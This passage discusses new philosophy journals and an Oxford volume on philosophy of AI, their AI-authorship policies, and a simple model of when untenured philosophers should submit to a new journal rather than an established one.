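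A new journal can earn a reputation faster if its editors already have one. All the chief and associate editors of the Journal of Philosophical Logic, which Springer Nature publishes, left together to start a free journal, Philosophical Logic, according to Daily Nous. Logicians already trusted them to choose articles, which made the new journal easier to trust. A famous publisher can help in the same way. Lazar also edits a new annual volume for Oxford University Press, announced in OSPAIC's *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, and philosophy departments will recognise the name "Oxford" even if nobody in them has heard of the series. Papers for its first conference, in Washington in June 2027, are due on 14 February, and the best one wins $10,000. The volume bans papers written by AI, whereas the Alignment Journal lets authors use AI as they like. Weinberg (2026), in *New*,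 quotes Lazar's complaint that philosophers of AI have often worked alone on the margins of the discipline.

For a philosopher without tenure, the choice between a new journal and an established one depends on how much time she has before her tenure deadline. Suppose an article in an established journal is worth 1, an article in a new one is worth *c*, and she is confident that the new journal would accept her paper. She can publish the paper only once, so she should choose the new journal only if *c* is greater than her chance of getting it into an established journal before the deadline. At the reported rates for Philosophical Studies, that chance is 68% with two years left and about 20% with time for only one decision. If her department gives the new journal half credit, she should try the established journals first and turn to the new one as the deadline gets close.

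If most junior philosophers reason this way, a new journal will get many of their papers after other journals have rejected them. It will need tenured researchers, or researchers at companies and nonprofits that don't count articles, to send it their best work first.
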